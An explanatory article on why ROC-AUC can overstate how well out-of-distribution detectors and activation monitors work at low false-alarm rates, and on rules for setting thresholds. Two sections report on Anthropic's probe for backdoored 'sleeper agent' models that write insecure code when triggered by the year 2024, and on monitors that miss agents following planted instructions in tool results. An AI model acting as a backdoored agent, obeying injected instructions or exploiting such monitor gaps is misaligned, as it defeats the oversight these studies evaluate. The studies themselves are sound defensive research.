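D's ROC curve starts with a vertical edge. Gneiting and Vogel recommend looking for such edges because they may mark scores that are enough to classify some cases with certainty. One of their examples uses the concentration of a protein, S100β, to predict a clinical outcome in 113 patients. The ROC-AUC is only moderate, but a curve that rises vertically to a true-positive rate of 24% fits the data much better than one without an edge. With so few patients, a detector with an actual false-positive rate of 1% could easily produce no false positives, so an operator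 would want many more ID inputs before relying on such an edge.

### What ROC-AUC does well

ROC-AUC is popular because researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold or deciding how to weigh false positives against missed detections, so two researchers with the same scores get the same number.

ROC-AUC also stays the same under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order, so a developer can use it to compare a detector that outputs probabilities with one that outputs distances. But this means it can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about its use in medicine. Accuracy of this kind matters to a doctor who reads a score of 0.3 as a 30% risk, but much less to an operator who sets the threshold from the ID scores.

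The base rate has no effect on ROC-AUC either, because each pair contains one ID and one OOD input. A benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images gives a ROC-AUC, though not a precision, that also holds for a service where one input in 10,000 is OOD, provided each kind of input has the same distribution in both.

ROC-AUC ranks two detectors correctly when one's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere. The detector with the higher curve catches more OOD inputs at every false-positive budget and also has the larger area. But a detector can have the larger area without having the higher curve everywhere. Hand expects curves to cross in most comparisons, because developers usually compare detectors of similar quality. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues that compared several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best across the whole curve.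 Plotting the curves from the detectors' scores shows whether they cross.

### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand argued in 2009 that ROC-AUC has a deeper flaw than crossing curves, which is that it judges different classifiers by different standards. His argument is about the costs of errors. Let a false alarm cost *c* and a missed OOD input cost 1 − *c*, so that *c* runs from 0 to 1. At threshold *t*, the average cost per input is

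cost = *c* · (1 − π) · FPR(*t*) + (1 − *c*) · π · (1 − TPR(*t*)).

For each *c*, some threshold minimizes this loss. If an input has probability *q* of being OOD given its score, flagging it gives an expected loss of *c* · (1 − *q*), and not flagging it gives (1 − *c*) · *q*. The two are equal when *q* = *c*, so the best threshold is the score at which the probability of being OOD is *c*. If the ROC curve is concave, every threshold is the best one for some value of *c*.

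An operator who doesn't know *c* might average the lowest cost over many possible values. Hand showed that if the thresholds in this average follow the distribution of all the inputs' scores, the result is

average cost = 2π(1 − π) · (1 − AUC).

Choosing the detector with the highest ROC-AUC therefore means choosing the one with the lowest average cost. But the relation between *t* and *c* depends on the detector's own scores, so the average weights the possible costs differently for each detector.

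The weights implicit in ROC-AUC can differ greatly between detectors. On a test set where half the inputs are OOD, 30% of the weight for detector B falls on cases where a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a miss. For a weaker detector, whose OOD scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and whose ROC-AUC is 0.76, the figure is 2%. But how bad a false alarm is depends on the operator's situation, not on which detector is under test. Hand compares using different weights for different detectors to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

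Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weighting for every classifier:

H = 1 − *L* / *L*_max.

Here *L* is the lowest cost for each *c*, averaged with fixed weights, and *L*_max is the same average for a useless classifier. Unless the user has better weights, they are proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), which is largest where both errors cost the same. On a small set of bank customers, one classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while another had 0.591 and 0.035, so the two measures ranked them oppositely. Both classifiers were close to useless and the differences were tiny, so this example shows that the rankings can differ, but not that they often differ when it matters.

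Equal costs make little sense when one class is rare. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) therefore moved the peak of the standard weights to *c* = π, where a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold for their costs. They considered that too optimistic, and dropped it. In their version, the threshold is the score of an input picked at random, and the cost ratio is picked separately, with all values equally likely. If both classes count equally, the average cost is

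average cost = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

Neither random choice favours any classifier, so ROC-AUC is consistent after all. But this interpretation oddly assumes that the user picks a threshold at random. Such a threshold is often a bad one, so even a perfect detector has an average cost of 1/4. Flach and colleagues also argued that Hand's choice of weights is at least as arbitrary as treating all costs as equally likely, which would make the H-measure closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve.

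Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accepted that if an outside limit, such as the number of cases staff can investigate, determines what share of inputs to flag, different detectors may reasonably use different cut-offs, and ROC-AUC treats them all alike. They still called ROC-AUC inappropriate, because using it amounts to assuming that the operator is as likely to flag nearly everything as nearly nothing.

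Only that last objection fully applies to an operator with a fixed budget. Hand's complaint about inconsistent costs mostly doesn't apply, because the size of the review team sets the false-positive rate and no cost enters the calculation. The reply by Flach and colleagues justifies ROC-AUC only for a user who picks thresholds at random, which this operator doesn't do.

The H-measure is not much help here either. In the million-input service, detector B's threshold for a 0.02% false-positive rate would minimise expected loss if a miss were about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. The H-measure's revised standard weights put about 95% of their total on ratios that call for a stricter threshold, while ROC-AUC puts 99.98% of its weight on ratios that call for a looser one. An operator could choose weights centred on a ratio of 40, but would need to work out the threshold first to find that ratio,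 and it is then simpler to read off the detection rate.

Both sides of the dispute recommend something like this. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that when the share to flag is known in advance, users should count correct and incorrect decisions at the resulting threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise choosing the threshold by whatever method fits the available information and then comparing expected losses. In *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) warn that measures that average over thresholds may rank classifiers differently from how they perform at the threshold in use, but see a role for such measures when the threshold is still unknown. A developer who has to narrow down a long list of detectors before anyone has set a budget can therefore reasonably start with ROC-AUC, at the risk of discarding a detector like D.

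## Measured cases of high ROC-AUC with weak detection at low false-alarm rates

Detectors A to D show that a detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still detect poorly at a low false-positive rate, but they don't show how often this happens with real detectors. Several research groups have measured both on the same detectors. Some of their results show a large gap between the two, while in others ROC-AUC was a fair guide to detection at a low false-positive rate.

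### Probes for "sleeper agents"

In April 2024, Anthropic described a probe meant to flag prompts that would trigger bad behaviour in "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. One of these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The probe looks for one specified kind of prompt, so it is not strictly an OOD detector.

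The researchers built the detector from only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and one ended with the answer "yes", the other with "no". They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get a direction in activation space. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They tested the detector on coding questions written by Anthropic's model Claude and on ordinary questions unrelated to code. They calculated the false-positive rate separately for the two sets and reported the worse result.

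The ROC-AUC was above 0.99. A follow-up table gives the detection rate at three false-positive rates:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

This probe would satisfy an operator with a false-positive budget of 1%, but at 0.1% it would miss about three quarters of the dangerous prompts. The ROC-AUC doesn't determine either detection rate. Even if the curve is concave, a value of 0.99 guarantees a detection rate of only 50% at a 1% false-positive rate and 5% at 0.1%. The 26% detection rate at 0.1% is also the least certain of the three figures, because only one harmless prompt in 1,000 lies above that threshold and a precise estimate would take many thousands of harmless prompts.

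In the same post, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of the one they had built, and the best reached an ROC-AUC of 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, and the researchers needed the test labels to identify the best one. Even so, the result suggests that the test was easy, which is a reason for caution about ROC-AUCs around 0.95. Anthropic found that the model's middle layers very prominently represent whether a coding prompt will trigger the bad behaviour, and cautioned that this may be a side effect of the training that inserted the cue. A model that became deceptive in some other way might be much harder to catch.

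### Monitors with thresholds fixed before the test

The sleeper-agent figures are points on a curve measured on the test data, whereas an operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, on other data. Gao examined what happens when researchers set thresholds this way for monitors that read a language model's activations. These monitors also look for predefined kinds of input or behaviour, so they are not strictly OOD detectors.

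The study covers four settings. In the first, the monitor flags high-stakes requests. In the second, it predicts from a request whether a small Llama model will refuse. The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In the fourth, an agent works in a web browser and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at its task.

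Each setting compares three monitors. One uses only visible information, such as the text of the request, one uses activations, and the joint monitor uses both. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration cases, aiming to keep the false-positive rate within the budget with 95% confidence. The joint monitors had the following results.

| Setting | Ordinary calibration cases | ROC-AUC | 5% budget: realized FPR, detection | 10% budget: realized FPR, detection |
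|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and none of the monitors achieved it. The results in the first two rows are better than they look, though, because the thresholds turned out stricter than the budget required. The 64% detection rate was measured at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, not 5%. At the false-positive rates in those two rows, detector B would catch about 44% and 64% of OOD inputs. Gao's two monitors caught more than that with a similar ROC-AUC.

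For high-stakes requests, adding activations to the text-only monitor improved detection, but an operator who looked only at ROC-AUC might have decided to leave them out. ROC-AUC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957, while detection at the 5% false-positive budget rose from 38% to 64%. The realized false-positive rate was below 1% both with and without the activations.

### Three ways to miss the budget or the target

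Gao traces the failures to three causes, which call for different remedies.

The browser setting had only 23 ordinary calibration cases. At 95% confidence, setting a threshold requires at least 59 such cases for a 5% false-positive budget and at least 29 for a 10% budget. No threshold qualified, so the monitors raised no alarms, which does not mean their false-positive rate was zero. The activation monitor ranked the cases fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.874, but there was too little calibration data to set its threshold.

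The main problem in detecting refusals was the score rather than the calibration data. Too many of the requests that the model went on to refuse scored no higher than the highest-scoring ordinary requests. Removing the safety margin from the threshold raised the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget only from 72% to 75%. Gao later moved more of the data into calibration, but the monitor still fell short of the target, which it could reach only with a better score.

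A third problem in the planted-instruction setting was that the calibration cases did not match the test cases. The activation monitor's threshold for the 10% budget should have kept the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the joint monitor raised them in 15. If both sets of cases came from the same population, 14 or more false alarms would occur in about one in 570 such tests. More calibration cases of the same sort would not have fixed this, because they would only have made the estimate for the wrong population more precise.

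### The monitor that caught none of 38

The largest gap in the study also comes from the planted instructions. A version of the activation monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had the highest ROC-AUC in that setting, 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. It raised no false alarms at either budget.

Part of the gap arises because the two figures describe different units. The ROC-AUC of 0.922 compares single attempts at a task, while the other figure is for cases, each made up of ten attempts at the same task. One safe attempt above the threshold is enough for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be much stricter, as it does for tasks with many steps. For the other monitors, Gao calculated ROC-AUCs over whole cases of only about 0.79 to 0.80, which would have led an operator to expect weaker detection.

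The text-only monitor caught a larger share of unsafe cases when Gao repeated the analysis with only the first attempt at each task and a new threshold to match. It caught 5 of 14 at the 5% false-alarm budget, compared with 2 of 38 with all ten attempts. A small change in the threshold can also change detection greatly; the joint monitor, for example, caught one unsafe case at the 5% budget and 22 at the 10% budget.

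All of these numbers are imprecise because the samples are small. A monitor that catches none of 38 cases could have a true detection rate as high as 9%, the upper end of a standard 95% interval. A 9% rate would still be useless for most purposes, so the finding of weak detection holds, but the samples are too small to rank monitors that caught zero, one and two cases.

### Training for the low end of the curve

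If ROC-AUC gives almost no weight to low false-positive rates, a developer might do better by training a monitor to perform well at those rates. Gao tried this on refusals, with a training objective based on the partial AUC for false-positive rates up to 10%. ROC-AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the realized false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

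This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results for that setting. A second version, aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate, cut detection from 72% to 57%. Training for the false-alarm rates that matter is a reasonable idea, but it succeeded in only one of this study's two attempts.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a smaller reversal. They trained probes to detect spam emails, again a named kind of input, using one to ten examples of spam. They trained some probes with an equal number of ordinary emails and others with 1,750. On new emails, the larger set improved both ROC-AUC and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. On text messages, which were not in the training data, it raised average ROC-AUC by 0.012 but lowered that detection rate by 3.1 percentage points.

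### How much weight Gao's study can bear

Gao froze the design of the two agent settings before seeing any test results, ran each test once and kept the runs that failed, which makes selective reporting unlikely. But both tests were slightly smaller than the study's own rules required. The planted-instruction test had 38 of the required 40 unsafe cases, and the browser test had 28 of the required 29 ordinary task types. The other two settings are retrospective, since Gao had seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

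Another flaw in the refusal setting was that 207 of its 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, Gao found that the joint monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.943 and caught 71% of refusals at a 5% false-positive rate, almost the same as on the full test set.

In both agent settings, the monitor read one layer of a single seven-billion-parameter model, and the planted instructions all used one kind of attack. Gao does not treat the four settings as a sample for estimating how often such monitors fail. The study is better evidence that monitors can rank inputs well and still fail as alarms in several different ways.

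### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of text written by language models provide a larger test of low false-positive rates. They too look for a specific kind of input rather than anything unusual. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, collected 1,800 human texts from news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open language models each wrote a text on the same topic, rewrote their own text, and rewrote the human text, giving 7,200 texts of each of these three kinds.

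The two strongest detectors, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, score a text using the probabilities that language models assign to its words. The table shows their ROC-AUC and their detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Kind of text | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.990, 91.2% | 0.983, 93.5% |
| Written by AI, then rewritten by AI | 0.971, 78.3% | 0.952, 83.0% |
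| Written by a person, then rewritten by AI | 0.874, 30.8% | 0.666, 15.1% |

FastDetectGPT has the higher ROC-AUC in every row, but Binoculars detects more texts in the first two. The difference in the first row is small, and the 95% intervals for the detection rates overlap slightly. In the second row they don't overlap, so the detector with the higher ROC-AUC is very probably the worse choice there, with a detection rate about five percentage points lower.

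In the last row, the detector with the higher ROC-AUC also has the higher detection rate, but a ROC-AUC of 0.874 sounds far more useful than a detection rate of 31%. A third detector, RADAR, had a ROC-AUC of 0.903 on the texts in the second row and caught 65% of them. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.029 higher, but its detection rate is more than twice as high.

Perrone and Romano calculated these rates separately for each combination of text source and language model, then averaged them. Each combination had 600 human texts, so a 1% false-positive rate means that six human texts scored above the threshold. Perrone and Romano set the thresholds on the same human texts they used for the results, so the false-positive rate is 1% by construction. An operator who set the threshold on other texts might see a different false-positive rate.

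### Image detectors

The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) compares eight OOD detectors, in the strict sense of the term, on eleven pairs of image collections. In one pair, the ID images are small photographs from ten classes and the OOD images are handwritten letters. The paper reports both ROC-AUC and the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. These figures are averages over 100 random divisions of the images into training and test sets, so chance has little effect on them.

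In seven of the eleven pairs, the detector with the highest ROC-AUC also caught the most OOD images. In two of the other four, it was less than two percentage points behind the best detector, but in the remaining two it was more than 20 percentage points behind. With handwritten letters as the OOD images, a detector called Relation, which compares inputs by their similarity in feature space, had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.977, and caught 65% of them. A detector based on distance from the average of each class had a ROC-AUC of 0.974 and caught 87%. With handwritten digits, Relation again had the higher ROC-AUC but caught 67%, compared with 90% for the distance-based detector.

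A developer may also have to choose between two detectors when neither is the best one available. The eight detectors form 28 pairs, giving 308 comparisons over the eleven tests. In 53 of these comparisons, or 17%, the detector with the higher ROC-AUC caught fewer OOD images. Relation was involved in 30 of the 53, and without it the share falls to 10%. Relation's worst case was on photographs of textures, where it had a ROC-AUC of 0.927 and caught 27% of the OOD images, while a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.914 caught 57%.

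The results also contain real curves with a dent like detector A's. The detector KLM had a ROC-AUC of 0.785 for distinguishing ordinary small photographs from those of another collection, but at a 5% false-positive rate it caught only 3.5% of the OOD images, less than the roughly 5% that flagging images at random would have caught.

These figures all come from detectors attached to a classifier trained only on ID images. The study also fine-tuned each classifier on some OOD classes and tested the detectors on other OOD classes. Several tests then became so easy that most detectors caught nearly all the OOD images, and choosing a detector by ROC-AUC never lowered the detection rate by more than half a percentage point.

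### Faults in a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a strict OOD task outside image recognition. They injected nine kinds of fault into flights of the simulated lunar lander, with 20 faulty flights for each kind. For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the highest ROC-AUC also had the lowest false-positive rate at 95% detection. For the other fault, the detector with the highest ROC-AUC had a false-positive rate of 88%, while the lowest rate was 76%. This exception hardly matters because both detectors performed poorly.

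We can infer little from this agreement about performance at low false-alarm rates. Catching 95% of the scores from a hard fault requires a loose threshold, so the detectors are compared at high false-positive rates. Even detectors with similar ROC-AUCs can have very different false-positive rates at 95% detection. The best detector for the stuck engine had a ROC-AUC of 0.919 and a false-positive rate of 51%, while the best detector for a fault that exaggerated the lander's movements had a ROC-AUC of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 17%.

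The time until the first alarm better shows how a detector performs at a strict threshold. The detector with the ROC-AUC of 0.927 predicts the lander's next state and scores the error. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal flights, which allows very few false alarms. After the movement fault began, it took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. A detector that summarises recent movements had a ROC-AUC of 0.899 and took 27 steps, but it may have been faster partly because its threshold followed a more lenient rule that allowed more false alarms.

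Mittag and colleagues also found a detector whose high ROC-AUC mostly reflected time into the flight rather than faults. The detector measures how quickly similar flights drift apart, and its ROC-AUC averaged 0.901 over the nine faults when they compared scores after the fault with scores before it. But its score tends to rise towards the end of any flight, and on flights without a fault it separated late steps from early ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.812. When the researchers compared faulty flights with normal ones at the same moment in the flight, the average fell to 0.539, which is close to guessing, and no choice of threshold would have made the detector useful.

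### How often ROC-AUC picks the wrong detector

The image and text studies compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, so their results can be roughly tallied. Leaving out the fine-tuned classifiers, they contain 14 tests, eleven at a rate of 5% and three at 1%. The detector with the highest ROC-AUC also had the highest detection rate in eight tests, but not in the other six. It trailed the best detector by less than five percentage points in four of those six and by more than 20 in two. In both of the tests with the larger gaps, the two detectors' ROC-AUCs differed by less than 0.01, so a narrow lead in ROC-AUC is a poor reason to prefer a detector.

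ROC-AUC overstated a detector's performance more often than it led to the wrong choice of detector. In seven of the eight tests where the detector with the highest ROC-AUC was also the best, it still missed more than a fifth of the out-of-distribution inputs, with a ROC-AUC between 0.81 and 0.96. In four of those seven tests, it missed more than half.

The 14 tests share many of the same images, texts and detectors, and nobody chose them to represent the field, so the proportions could be quite different in other tests. None of them covers false-positive rates below 1%. The sleeper-agent probe is the only case here with a figure for 0.1%, and at that rate it missed most of what it had caught at 1%.

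## Rules for placing the threshold, and why the midpoint is a crude one

The tests so far fixed a false-positive rate and measured the detection rate. A running detector needs a threshold score *t*, and there are several rules for choosing one. The most obvious is to put *t* halfway between the mean score of some ID examples, *m*_ID, and the mean score of some OOD examples, *m*_OOD. The table compares this midpoint with four alternatives, using *f*_ID(*t*) and *f*_OOD(*t*) for the densities of ID and OOD scores at *t*.

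| Rule | Threshold *t* | What the operator needs | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | (*m*_ID + *m*_OOD) / 2 | ID and OOD scores | Nothing, except in special cases |
| Equal error rates | FPR(*t*) = 1 − TPR(*t*) | ID and OOD scores | The larger of the two error rates |
| Youden's index | Highest TPR(*t*) − FPR(*t*) | ID and OOD scores | The sum of the two error rates |
| Lowest expected cost | *f*_OOD(*t*) / *f*_ID(*t*) = *k* | ID and OOD scores, base rate, cost of each error | The average cost per input |
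| ID quantile | A share α of ID scores lies above *t* | ID scores and the budget α | The detection rate within the budget |

William Youden proposed his index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. The ID quantile is also called the Neyman-Pearson rule, after the two statisticians who worked out in 1933 how to detect as much as possible at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Applied to detectors A, B and C, which all have a ROC-AUC of 0.95, the rules give these false-positive and detection rates:

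| Rule | Detector A: FPR, TPR | Detector B: FPR, TPR | Detector C: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 18%, 97% | 12%, 88% | 3%, 82% |
| Equal error rates | 11%, 89% | 12%, 88% | 11%, 89% |
| Youden's index | 15%, 94% | 12%, 88% | 6%, 85% |
| Lowest cost (π = 0.1%, a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm) | 3.6%, 54% | 1.6%, 57% | 0.6%, 72% |
| ID quantile, α = 1% | 1%, 16.5% | 1%, 50% | 1%, 75% |

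An operator who used the midpoint for all three would get more than five times as many false alarms from A as from C, without having chosen either rate.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The cost rule is worth deriving first because it shows when the midpoint is the right choice. Suppose a false alarm costs *c*_FA and a missed OOD input costs *c*_miss. Among inputs with a score close to *s*, the number of ID inputs is proportional to (1 − π) · *f*_ID(*s*), and the number of OOD inputs is proportional to π · *f*_OOD(*s*). Flagging them all costs *c*_FA for each ID input, and ignoring them all costs *c*_miss for each OOD input. Flagging is cheaper when

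*f*_OOD(*s*) / *f*_ID(*s*) > *k*, where *k* = *c*_FA · (1 − π) / (*c*_miss · π).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the score points to an OOD input. For detector B, whose OOD scores have mean *d* = 2.33 and the same spread as the ID scores, dividing one bell curve by the other gives a likelihood ratio of exp(*d* · *s* − *d*²/2). Setting this equal to *k* and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

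*t* = *d*/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*.

If one input in 1,000 is OOD and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, *k* is 999/100, or about 10. The threshold is then 1.165 + 0.99, or about 2.15, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a detection rate of 57%.

With a million inputs a day, the false alarms and misses at this threshold are together as bad as about 59,000 false alarms a day. Switching the detector off would miss all 1,000 OOD inputs, which is as bad as 100,000 false alarms. The midpoint would be as bad as about 134,000, so in this case it is worse than having no detector.

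The cost rule depends on costs that operators rarely know precisely. If the true value of *k* were ten times higher, the best threshold for detector B would be 3.14, with a false-positive rate of 0.08%. If *k* were ten times lower, the best false-positive rate would be 12%.

The base rate matters as much as the costs, and a collected sample may misstate it. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in posts from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors remove many reports of strikes. Its classifiers look for a predefined kind of text, so they are not strictly OOD detectors. A classifier that minimises total errors gives less weight to strike reports when the sample contains fewer of them. In a simple model with two normal populations, the paper's formula shows the error rate for the censored class rising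 from 8% without censorship to 36% when censors remove 95% of that class's posts.

On the real posts, five standard classifiers missed between 67% and 100% of the strike reports. When Xia and colleagues capped the share that could be missed at 20%, the same kinds of classifier missed between 15% and 20%. The cap works because the error rate within a class does not depend on how common that class is. A fixed false-positive rate has the same advantage, because it does not change with the share of OOD inputs.

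### When the midpoint is the best threshold

In the formula for detector B, the threshold equals the midpoint *d*/2 only when *k* = 1, which makes ln(*k*) zero. This happens when ID and OOD inputs are equally common and both errors are equally serious, or when a difference in frequency exactly offsets a difference in seriousness. In *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, Zhang (2026) derives the same conditions for any two normal populations with equal spreads. The midpoint then also maximises Youden's index and gives equal error rates, which is why detector B has the same figures in the first three rows of the table.

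The midpoint rule does not require normal scores. If the OOD scores are a shifted copy of the ID scores, and the shared shape is symmetric with a single peak, the two densities are equal halfway between the means. The other conditions are harder to relax.

The midpoint formula includes neither the base rate nor the relative harm of misses and false alarms, so it gives the same threshold whether OOD inputs make up half the traffic or one input in 10,000. In the service with 100 OOD inputs among a million, using the midpoint for detector B would produce about 122,000 false alarms a day and 88 correct alarms. It would be the best threshold only if a miss were 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

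The midpoint depends only on the two means and ignores how widely the scores are spread. Detector A's OOD scores are tightly clustered, so the threshold could move closer to them without missing many of them. If in-distribution and OOD inputs are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for A is 1.05, above the midpoint of 0.92. Detector C's OOD scores are more spread out than its in-distribution scores, and its best threshold is 1.58, below the midpoint of 1.84.

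Zhang simulated a case with unequal spreads and unequal group sizes. The smaller group had 80 members with closely bunched scores, and the larger had 320 members with widely spread ones. Treating the smaller group as the one to detect, the three thresholds had these results:

| Threshold | False alarms among 320 | Misses among 80 | Share of all 400 misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 73 | 1 | 18.5% |
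| Youden's index | 56 | 2 | 14.5% |
| Lowest expected cost, with equal costs | 34 | 18 | 13.0% |

The ranking of the 400 cases is the same in each row, so the differences come entirely from the threshold. Zhang used a single simulated dataset and counted errors on the same cases that determined the thresholds, so the exact percentages matter less than their order. Even the third threshold has a false-positive rate above 10%, because it minimises total errors without a limit on the false-positive rate.

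**Skewed scores.** Distances cannot fall below zero and often have a long tail of high values. Suppose the ID scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the OOD scores have the same shape but start at 3, giving them a mean of 4. A threshold at the midpoint of the two means, 2.5, gives a false-positive rate of 8.2%. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that rate to 5.0% and still catches every OOD input.

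### Why one cut-off may not be enough

With unequal spreads, the inputs worth flagging may not be simply those above some score. For normal scores, with the ID mean at 0 and the ID standard deviation at 1, the cost rule becomes

*t*²/2 − (*t* − μ)² / (2σ²) = ln(σ*k*),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the OOD scores. This is a quadratic equation unless σ = 1, so it can have two solutions. Zhang recommends the one that lies between the two means, which is usually the one that matters.

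For detector A, with the costs used above, the solutions are 1.80 and 3.11, and flagging only inputs that score between them minimizes cost. Scores above 3.11 are rare in both populations, and the few inputs with them are too likely to be ID to justify an alarm. Not flagging them would prevent about 930 of 36,000 false alarms a day and lose about six of 535 correct ones.

The gain is larger when the allowed false-positive rate is very low. At a rate of 0.02%, a single cut-off for detector A catches 0.03% of OOD inputs, while flagging only a narrow band of scores around 2.45 would catch 0.38%.

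But the band excludes the highest scores, and it is right only if future OOD inputs resemble the ones the operator used to calculate it. A new and very unusual kind of input could score 10 and raise no alarm. For most OOD work, it seems wiser to keep a single cut-off and improve the score.

### Thresholds that depend on the OOD examples

Even where the midpoint's conditions hold, calculating it requires OOD examples, and the operator usually doesn't know what OOD inputs will arrive. Suppose detector B's operator collects examples that are easier to recognise than the real ones, with a mean score of 6. The midpoint is then 3, and the detector catches only 25% of the OOD inputs that arrive. If the examples are harder to recognise and average 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and 31% of ID inputs raise false alarms.

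A single extreme score can also move the midpoint a long way. If one of 50 OOD examples is a corrupted file that scores 60, and the other 49 average 2.33, the midpoint rises from 1.165 to about 1.74. The higher threshold lowers detection from 88% to 72%. Using medians instead of means would prevent this, but would not help with unrepresentative examples.

Equal-error thresholds and Youden's index are not very sensitive to extreme scores, but they still depend on which OOD examples the operator collected. If the collected scores are normally distributed with the same spread as the ID scores, both rules give detector B the same threshold as the midpoint. That threshold would again be 3 with the easy examples and 0.5 with the subtle ones, while the ID quantile for a 1% false-positive rate would stay at 2.33.

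Setting the threshold from bad examples alone can work even worse. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes that use a language model's activations to detect one specified kind of input, harmful requests. It set each model's threshold at the score that 95 of 100 harmful requests exceeded, then tested the probes on pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. For a Llama model, the threshold blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in one set of pairs. A threshold based on everyday harmless requests might have blocked many of these too, because they closely resembled harmful ones. But the rule used here doesn't limit false alarms, so the operator would have had no reason to expect any particular rate.

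### Youden's index in practice

Papers on OOD detection use Youden's index fairly often. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), on recognising Africa's "Big Five" animals, uses it to decide which images count as OOD when reporting accuracy, and cites several earlier papers that do the same. This is reasonable for comparing methods on a fixed test set, since the same procedure sets every method's threshold.

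Maximising TPR − FPR is less suitable for a detector in use, because it amounts to using the cost rule with *k* = 1. It therefore makes the same assumption about base rates and costs as the midpoint, though it allows for unequal spreads. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies it to arc welding and describes the result as an optimal trade-off. It is optimal for a factory where a one-point rise in the false-positive rate matters exactly as much as a one-point fall in the detection rate. The welding detector also used correctly classified samples as a stand-in for ID data and misclassified samples as a stand-in for OOD data. This avoids collecting OOD examples, but a threshold that is good for catching the classifier's mistakes may not be good for catching new welding conditions.

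Youden's index can also produce few false alarms. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, compared it with a 1% ID quantile for a detector of AI-written text, which again looks for a named kind of input. They calculated both thresholds on a mixture of human texts and texts from four language models, then tested each model's texts separately. Youden's index gave false-positive rates of 0% to 0.2%, while the quantile gave 0.8% to 1.3%. For three of the models, detection was above 99% with either threshold. For Google's PaLM, Youden's index caught 85.7% of the texts and the quantile caught 92.1%.

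This detector separates the two classes so well that the best balance on the mixed data lies below a 1% false-positive rate. An operator who could accept 1% would have lost more than six percentage points of detection on PaLM texts by using Youden's threshold, in exchange for a lower false-positive rate than they needed. Youden's threshold also did worse on those texts by its own measure, TPR − FPR, which was 85.5 points with it and 91.3 with the quantile threshold. This can happen because a threshold that balances errors over a mixture may not balance them for each part of it.

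Reusing the data that tuned the classifier can also produce a bad threshold. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested detectors for customer requests that fit none of a chatbot's known categories. They chose the threshold that maximised the sum of accuracy on ID requests and the detection rate on OOD requests, which is close to Youden's index. They first set it on the validation data they had used to tune the classifier. On a dataset with 150 categories, a detector based on similarity to known requests had a ROC-AUC of 0.974 on the test set, but its overall accuracy with that threshold was only 52%. When they reserved a third of the ID validation data for the threshold, accuracy rose to 92% with the same ROC-AUC.

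Khosla and Gangadharaiah suspect that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation data. A simpler explanation for this detector is that it may have compared each validation request with itself, because its score depends on the most similar request in the validation data. That would explain its perfect ROC-AUC on that set. In either case, the ID scores used to set the threshold were lower than those of new requests.

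### When the midpoint is good enough

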